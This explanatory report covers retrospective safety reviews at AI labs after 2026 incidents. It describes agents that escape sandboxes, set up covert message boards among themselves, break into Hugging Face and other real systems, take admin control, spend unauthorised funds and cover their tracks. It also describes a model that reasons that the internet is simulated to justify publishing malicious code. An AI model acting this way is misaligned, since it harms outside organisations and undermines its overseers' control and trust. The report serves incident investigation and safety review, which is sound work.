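# Retrospective safety reviews of frontier AI models and the sharing of their findings between laboratories

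## What a retrospective safety review is

A retrospective safety review is a search through what an AI developer's models have already done in tests, training and everyday use for safety failures that nobody caught at the time, and an analysis of why those failures happened. This report covers reviews of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. People in the field call the companies that develop these models laboratories, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known.

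The practice spread in the summer of 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. (An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions on a computer, with little or no human direction.) Anthropic then went back through its own records, found three break-ins by its models that it had missed, and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this work "a large-scale retrospective review". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applies the phrase more narrowly, to the company's rereading of what its models wrote and did during training and testing. The wider sense is more useful because a review can also cover network logs, staff decisions and the set-up of the tests.

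### The basic terms

A review examines individual runs. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from start to finish. Its stored record, the transcript, holds the instructions, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its actions and their results. The chain of thought may not reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour, but it can preserve things that no other record would. In one run that Anthropic found, its model Mythos 5 was about to publish a malicious software package. It wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrote out reasons for thinking that the internet it was using was a simulation, and published the package. Network records alone would have shown the upload but not this reasoning.

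Much of a model's behaviour on such tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator who has several checkpoints can compare them to estimate when a behaviour first appeared.

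Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access limits that a developer places around a model, as distinct from its training. Developers often switch some of them off when they test a model's hacking ability, to learn what it can do when nothing blocks it. Some of those tests come from an evaluation partner, an outside firm that builds or runs safety tests for a developer. Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

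An incident is an event in which a model acted against its developer's intent or authorisation and caused harm or gained access it should not have had. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm, because of luck or a safeguard. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes a clear near miss. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research agency, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and the project's owner happened to notice and rejected it. The same model did much the same thing in Anthropic's tests when it published a package, but nobody read the code in time. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

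### How it differs from testing, monitoring and auditing

Pre-release testing puts a model into situations that the tester has chosen. In adversarial tests described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the model could finish its task only by escaping its sandbox (the sealed-off computer on which it was working). The testers knew what they were looking for, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A retrospective reviewer works with records made for another purpose, which may well have been a pre-release test, as it was at both OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026.

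Live monitoring tracks runs as they happen, so that someone can step in. On 19 July 2026 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials on its internal network, and the company began stopping the evaluation behind it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that on 27 June a monitoring tool had already flagged agents searching for vulnerabilities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), he says the company took this for part of the evaluation and carried on. If he is right, the tool detected the activity, but the people who read the alert misinterpreted it. A retrospective reviewer, who knows what happened later, can interpret the same alert differently.

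A general audit assesses whether a developer's controls are sound and can begin without a suspected failure. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Such an audit may well uncover an old incident, and Apollo's access includes records of behaviour that OpenAI has already flagged. But it mainly examines the current controls, whereas a retrospective review has to account for particular past events.

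### The Hugging Face incident

The behaviour behind the break-in began in training, about two months earlier. Understanding AI, drawing on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, traces it to 8 May. OpenAI had given a model a spreadsheet task with links to files that its sandbox blocked. The model probed the sandbox's limits and failed to get out, but it found a way to leave messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. Other agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, found the messages and began using the server as a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same server, and the method spread.

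On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, closed a route that the agents had used, and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board as a side effect. Evaluations then resumed. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, another team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The company therefore already had the relevant facts, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

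By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way out. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises so hard that some may have no known solution. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Using login credentials they found exposed on the internet and previously unknown software flaws, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July and took some private data and more credentials. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to the METR investigation summarised in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Some agents declined to take part and wrote that targeting Hugging Face was unethical.

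Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI models. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, the company first tried Anthropic's models for the defence, but their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one, so it switched to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. Those agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Investigators traced the activity after the alert of 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July. Citing the Black Hat talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face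 to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

In its July statement, OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, which is consistent with the alert on its own network. But by then the victim had stopped the intrusion and told the public about it.

### From July to November 2026

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It searched more than 141,000 runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest then known dating from April. On 27 July it notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It published its account on 30 July. The sandboxes in these tests had live internet access by mistake, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with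 a real company, and the model broke into the real one. The second case involved the booby-trapped package. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets online and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

In early August Meta disclosed that a model of its own had also hacked into an outside company. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside a separate analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In early September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The same article cites a Reuters finding, based on evidence from six independent investigators, that OpenAI's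 agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six new cases and, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that these were the company's first reports under a new disclosure framework. On 25 September, OpenAI said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported the same day that the company was still trying to learn how far the activity had gone. Bonta alleges that an agent escaped during a training session on 20 September. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause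 in training and evaluating its most advanced models. By Bonta's account, the pause lasted only until about the end of the month.

Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that in early October OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. On 26 June another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this only in September. OpenAI's disclosure page then listed 19 incidents, most from May or June.

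In a suit filed on 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported to his office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

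None of these totals is a good way to compare developers. Anthropic's first three incidents cover six runs, while OpenAI's single Hugging Face incident covers some 700 agents. The largest figure in circulation comes from Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But as Asianet Newsable explains, some of that activity came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to make models misbehave.

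### Two post-mortems from 2025

Developers had reviewed their own failures before, in milder cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reviews the changes in training and the decision to release. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the other test results looked good and OpenAI released it.

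Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) examines three overlapping faults in the servers and software that deliver Claude's answers. The faults had made some of those answers worse for several weeks. One sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of job. Anthropic also examined why its routine checks had not caught the decline.

Both companies began with a problem that users could see and complain about, and worked back to its cause. Neither searched transcripts for unauthorised actions that had gone unnoticed, and no model had broken into anything. In July 2026 Anthropic started instead from a rival's bad news and a large store of records.

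A search that starts that way has no obvious boundary, and it raises three questions. What should a developer examine if it cannot read everything? Should the developer or an outside party do the review, and should the law require it? How can a developer share its findings with competitors whose models may be doing the same thing?

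## What a review should examine

Before anyone reads a transcript, a developer has to decide which activity, period and models its review will cover. It also has to decide what it wants to learn about each incident and which of its published safety statements it will recheck afterwards. If it chooses poorly, even the most careful reviewers can miss an incident.

### Which activity

Anthropic's first search, in July 2026, covered cybersecurity evaluations in which its staff believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the January break-in among them.

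Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a model starts to do part of its task). It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. However, the wider search began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An agent that misuses its developer's internal network, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of a research cluster, may leave no such signs. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence about break-ins over the open internet but weaker evidence about misconduct inside the company.

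A review should examine evaluations, because developers set models hacking tasks there with some safeguards off, but it should also cover training and internal use. OpenAI's agents first learned to leave one another messages during training. Staff at a laboratory use its newest models for ordinary work, often before the public can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in this way. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped sandboxes, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results and tried to cover their tracks.

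Product transcripts are harder to search because they contain customers' private work. Anthropic thinks the behaviour it found is unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't told to mount a cyberattack and more safeguards are on. This is a plausible prediction, which a review of product transcripts could test.

A review should examine partners' work as a separate item. The same outside firm built all four tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Anthropic's assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, and the company plans to assess that incident separately. A developer that searches only the tests it ran itself would miss such an incident.

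### Which period and which models

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack focused on 7 to 13 July. According to METR's summary, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure were out of scope. OpenAI set those terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that the agents had been active for two months. By 7 July they had already set up their first message board and found a way onto the internet. An investigator who starts there can work out how the agents coordinated the attack, but is unlikely to learn how they came to coordinate. OpenAI's own report covers the two months in less depth.

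A review should cover the whole time the weakness existed, not just the period when it caused damage. If nobody knows when a sandbox first had internet access, reviewers can work backwards until they reach runs in which it demonstrably had none. When Anthropic examined the runs it had missed, the date of its earliest known incident moved from April back to January.

Reviewing companies over the same fixed window makes them easier to compare. METR's risk report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 at all four companies, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. But the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack began in May, so an assessor relying on that window alone could not have seen it.

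A review should cover unreleased models as well as released ones. Two of Anthropic's four incidents involved models that the public never used: an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. At OpenAI, an unreleased prototype took part in the attack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has so far studied the Opus 4.6 checkpoint less closely than the other models, partly because it found that incident last and partly because the checkpoint comes from an older model with a different mix of training tasks. Those are fair reasons to study it later, but an old checkpoint can also help show how long a behaviour has existed.

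Reviewers can also examine a single training run in depth. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the scope of METR's first assessment under OpenAI's November agreements, which covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitor outputs. METR can follow a behaviour from one checkpoint to the next, but it cannot tell from one run whether others produced the same behaviour. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend), and OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment's scope was narrower.

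### METR's questions

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a particular way. METR wants developers to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead this work or at least review it closely.

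Some of METR's questions, as The Decoder summarises them, concern what happened. Investigators should find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether separate copies of a model colluded. They should also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Existing records are unlikely to answer that, so investigators have to run the model again under changed conditions. METR therefore asks for the ability to run every model involved, and for complete transcripts or the test environments themselves, so that outsiders can reconstruct the incident.

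METR's risk report (2026) grades incidents on two scales that can help a review. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. An incident can involve overreach without deceptiveness. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real systems, but the company found no attempt to conceal the evidence.

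METR's other questions concern causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. To answer them, investigators would need to interview staff and run classifiers over the training data. A classifier here is a model given written instructions to label each record, so that investigators can count how often similar incidents occurred during training. A more thorough investigation would include ablations, which are experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

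METR's list deals less directly with how often a behaviour occurs outside training, a rate that depends heavily on which runs a review counts. Anthropic's July search found six offending runs among roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. But attacking a real system would have looked useful in few of those runs. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world. Even so, a review that published only the rate across all past runs would make the behaviour look far rarer than it may be when the opportunity arises.

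### Sorting causes into types

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the "human factors" methods used in aviation accident investigation, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Its framework for agents covers three types of cause and lists the records an investigator needs to check each one.

*System factors* are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and the scaffolding (code that feeds information to the model and carries out its commands). To check them, investigators need technical documentation, a log of changes in each version, and records from the scaffolding. In serious cases, they may need access to the model itself.

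*Contextual factors* are the conditions of a particular use: how someone worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. The relevant records are the user's instructions, the web pages or other material the agent read, and details of each tool, such as its version, permissions and any errors.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and his co-authors say the term does not imply a human-like mind. The main evidence for these errors is the agent's chain of thought, answers and actions. For all three types, timestamps and settings such as the exact model version help investigators reconstruct the event.

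Ezell and colleagues use their framework to study EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and an investigator would need the chain of thought to begin choosing between them.

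### A test that was not sealed

Anthropic's Mythos 5 case is a good trial of both approaches. The model published a malicious package during a test that should have had no internet access, then used credentials leaked from one of the computers that installed it to enter a security company's database.

An investigator using the framework would quickly find several contextual factors. The instructions contained a false statement, the sandbox had a connection it should not have had, and nobody had told the model which systems were in scope. The missing safeguards would count as a system factor, and the model's belief that it was in a simulation would look like an error of understanding. Together, these findings suggest that the model received bad information and reasoned from it.

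Anthropic said something close to this in July, when it described the incidents as nearer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that account and now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

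Asking METR's question about other circumstances would have exposed the problem sooner. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the false instruction cannot be the whole explanation. The framework provides for reconstructing an incident, but an investigator who has already classified the behaviour as an error has less reason to test whether the model would have done the same without the false instruction.

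AI Investigations, an online resource for people who investigate AI incidents, makes the related criticism that the framework does not cover goal-directed behaviour or the weighing of competing hypotheses. This is a little harsh, since the framework's list of decision errors includes choosing or ranking goals wrongly. But the framework defines a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, which is an awkward description of a model that pursued its assigned task too hard. The site also advises investigators to treat a model's statements about itself as artefacts rather than testimony, and to check whether the agent could have altered its own record.

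The framework does better on the details of the test. METR's list covers "conditions" in general, whereas Ezell's categories include the wording of the task and the permissions on each tool. Those details mattered a great deal in the Opus 4.7 case. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have helped there, but there is less reason to think they would have stopped Mythos 5.

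Neither approach pays enough attention to the people involved. A review should establish who was supposed to check that the sandbox was sealed, and why Anthropic and its partner failed to notice the traffic for months, when each of these runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. METR's request for staff interviews would let investigators ask, and Ezell's system factors include design choices. But the aviation scheme that the framework cites as a model has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, and the three types of cause for agents include no equivalent. A review needs one because studying the AI model would not explain why the leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May.

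Mitchell, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, argues that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved. People built agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and the agents did what people had asked. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful. The two views are compatible. Anthropic believes a properly isolated test would have prevented its incidents, and also says its models should behave acceptably when isolation fails.

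### When the safeguard is missing

All these questions begin with something a model did, but a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 began with a setting and was dangerous even if no model misbehaved. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's risk report, says that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop a would-be attacker.

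A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the platform did not log dangerous requests or send any to a reviewer. The evidence survived only in the raw transcripts, so anyone who checked the safety logs would have found nothing and might have concluded that there was no problem.

Anthropic used another of its models, Sonnet 5, to review the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers so that the developer can fix them. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly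 because most of the conversations were short.

The sampling could have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer, because that person's requests would look like red-teaming and staff read fewer than one in ten of the flagged transcripts in that group. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The search lowers the odds that anyone misused the models but does not rule it out.

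In April, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters.

A search for misbehaving models could have missed both failures, because the model may simply have answered questions. To find them, a reviewer has to start from a list of safeguards, identify which traffic each one should have covered, and check the settings and raw records to see whether it did. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other similar gaps existed.

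### Which safety claims no longer hold

Developers publish system cards and risk reports assuming that their sandboxes are sealed, their filters are running and their logs are complete. When a review shows that one of these assumptions was false, someone should recheck every published claim that relied on it. Anthropic did this with its February 2026 risk report, which had ignored the contractor platforms. The company had rated the risk from its models as very low, but now says that the risk at the time was low, which is one step higher.

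Anthropic also raised its current estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing the recent incidents. Its reasoning for this change is less firm. According to The Next Web, the company said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating and that the change reflected uncertainty. Outsiders can learn more from being told which argument failed than from a new rating.

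A review should examine pre-release testing in the same way. Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of the behaviour, but its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since acknowledged that it had never run a test using a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no in-scope solution. Readers of the old system cards need to know this because good results on the tests Anthropic did run were weaker evidence than they appeared.

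Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft August report for omissions. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms. One was that a section was too reassuring, because the mechanism it relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. A review should compare each claim with the internal record in this way, though a model checking its own maker's assessment of models like itself cannot replace an outside reviewer.

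### How wide to go

Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first and found no further incident of similar severity. The wider search was still worthwhile because the first had missed one of the four incidents now known, and Anthropic could only learn how much else it had missed by looking further. A null result is also more useful to outsiders when the search is wide.

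Staffing is the harder limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because "employee-level access means employee-level volume". Reviewers with access to everything may spend their time keeping up with the documents and still leave many unread. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. This is a reason to add staff and set clear priorities, but not to let the developer choose which records to leave out.

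Privacy concerns mostly affect the review of product chats, which may contain medical details or a company's secrets. Often the developer no longer has them. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. Anthropic could search eleven months of contractor chats only because it still had the transcripts. Under the framework's proposed compromise, developers would keep full logs for a limited period, and for longer when an investigation begins or when agents do riskier work, such as spending money. Incident reports would include redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. Test and training records generally raise fewer privacy problems, so a developer has less excuse for leaving them out of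 a review.

The strongest argument for starting with a narrow review is that a full one delays the findings. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests smaller initial inquiries to establish the basic facts. Other developers may have the same fault and need to hear about it quickly. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began looking, which let them hear early, but it later had to correct both the number of incidents and the explanation. Missing one incident was acceptable given the benefit of publishing quickly. The error in the explanation was avoidable, because a first report can describe what the models did without saying why until someone has tested the explanation.

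## Searching millions of transcripts for incidents

Anthropic has described two searches of its own records in enough detail to follow step by step. The first search missed an incident that a better reader of transcripts would also have missed.

### The July search

The July search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic explains that four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and all four involved attacks on the same company.

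The fourth incident, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search did not cover. According to Anthropic's September assessment, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 was attempting a hacking exercise when it accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other ways to reach the target, found a route to the internet, and broke into a third party's machine, where it collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

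This transcript was not subtle, and Anthropic found the incident once it scanned the missing set in August. The July search had found three of the four known incidents, and no one has since found another in the 141,006 runs it covered. As far as anyone knows, a more capable model reading the same runs would still have found only those three.

Anthropic erred by selecting only the runs in which it believed a model could have got online, because mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the incidents. The January model got out by the same route that the internal research model later used, in the same partner's environment. A list of every run in that environment, regardless of beliefs about its network, would have included the January run. Network logs could also have identified it, since they record unintended connections. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its partner could have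 reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the evaluation logs live would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead describes the work as a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could run at that scale, and Anthropic's report as an account of how expensive it is to know what one's models have done. The search was expensive, but the January incident had turned up before the search of 481 million transcripts began. A complete inventory of test runs would have been much cheaper.

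### The second search

The second search began by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which narrowed them to 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and picked out the four known incidents. Anthropic says this search found no other case "of similar or worse severity". That does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic gives no count of them.

The overall recall of a two-stage search is the recall of the first stage multiplied by the recall of the second. If the first stage passes on 90% of the transcripts that contain incidents, and Claude recognises 90% of those, the search finds 81% of incidents. If the first stage passes on only half, the search can find at most half, even if Claude recognises every incident it receives. These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the recall of either stage. For the July search, the result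 must also be multiplied by the share of incidents whose transcripts are in the collection.

The first stage excluded about 472 million transcripts in which it detected no sign of internet access. This filter is sensible for finding break-ins over the open internet, since a model can hardly attack an outside company without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript. It is less reliable when a standard tool makes the connection and the transcript shows only a short command. It may also miss messages sent over a company's own network. OpenAI's agents, for example, sent most of their messages by creating folders with long descriptive names on an internal package server.

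The second stage has the opposite problem of too many false alarms. The four incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have to check 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A 1% rate would produce 92,000 false alarms. A developer can reduce the number by telling the model to flag only the clearest cases, but the model will then miss some real incidents.

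### What finding four out of four can prove

Anthropic's second search found all four incidents that were already known, but this is a weak test of its recall. If a search has recall r, and its chances of finding each incident are independent, its chance of finding all four is r⁴. Setting that equal to 5% gives r = 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47, so a search that misses more than half of all incidents would still find these four about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the result is compatible with recall as low as 47%.

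Even that figure is generous, because it treats the four as a random sample of all incidents. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they are probably easier to find than the rest. They also share a partner and an open route to the internet. If a search that can find one of them will nearly always find the others, the four provide little more evidence than a single case, for which the same calculation gives a lower limit of 5%.

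Comparing the two searches gives another estimate of how many incidents remain unfound, though it could be too low. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the first search found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three. The standard estimate of the total is therefore 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would leave none unfound. This method assumes that the searches are independent, but both of Anthropic's searches looked for internet access and relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they were likely to miss the same incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before the second search began.

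### What random sampling can do

Reading transcripts at random avoids the bias of any filter, but it is a poor way to find rare events. If staff read 962,000 of 481 million transcripts, or 0.2%, each bad run has a 1 in 500 chance of being among them. With seven bad runs, the chance of reading at least one is about 1.4%. Staff would have a 95% chance of reading at least one only if there were roughly 1,500 bad runs.

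A modest sample also cannot show that the discarded transcripts contain no incidents. Suppose staff read 3,000 of the 472 million that the first stage discarded and found none. They could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the discarded transcripts contained an incident, but 0.1% is more than 470,000 transcripts. To be equally confident that fewer than ten such transcripts remained, they would have to read about 120 million and still find none.

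Sampling works much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. Anthropic used it to estimate how often Mythos 5, during training, excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It sampled episodes from the relevant families of tasks, had a model grade them, and estimated from the results that this happened in about 0.025% of all training episodes, or one in 4,000. At that rate, a random sample of 12,000 episodes would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

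A developer looking for rare incidents should therefore read more of the transcripts where they are likely. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had lost its assigned target or had failed for a long time to break into it. At OpenAI, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Repeated attempts to abandon a task, as in the January run, are also easy to search for. A model's own admissions are less dependable. In the January transcript, the model raised the possibility that the target was an unrelated third party in only 1% of its passages of reasoning, so a search for expressions of doubt would have found little.

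### Measuring recall with a second record

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack independently in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and directly measured how much was missing from the transcripts OpenAI first gave them. Anthropic's searches lack such a measurement. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the software flaws that the agents exploited. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board. They took 100 messages at random and tried to find the run that each one came from.

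Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them to their source. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them, though the true share is probably slightly higher. The transcripts had been chosen for their relevance to the attack, yet they contained less than a third of its activity.

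A simpler search replaced it. OpenAI pulled every transcript from the relevant tests between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the server folder the agents had used as their board. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, for a combined total of about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues then repeated the test with another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely or certain author, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in the new set produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

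The method works because the board recorded the agents' activity separately from the transcripts. Other developers could do the same with network logs by taking 100 unexpected outside connections at random, identifying the run behind each, and counting how many of those runs the search had selected. The method cannot count agents that left no trace on the board. OpenAI estimated that the folder held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through that server, but the investigators found signs that agents had also passed files through outside services.

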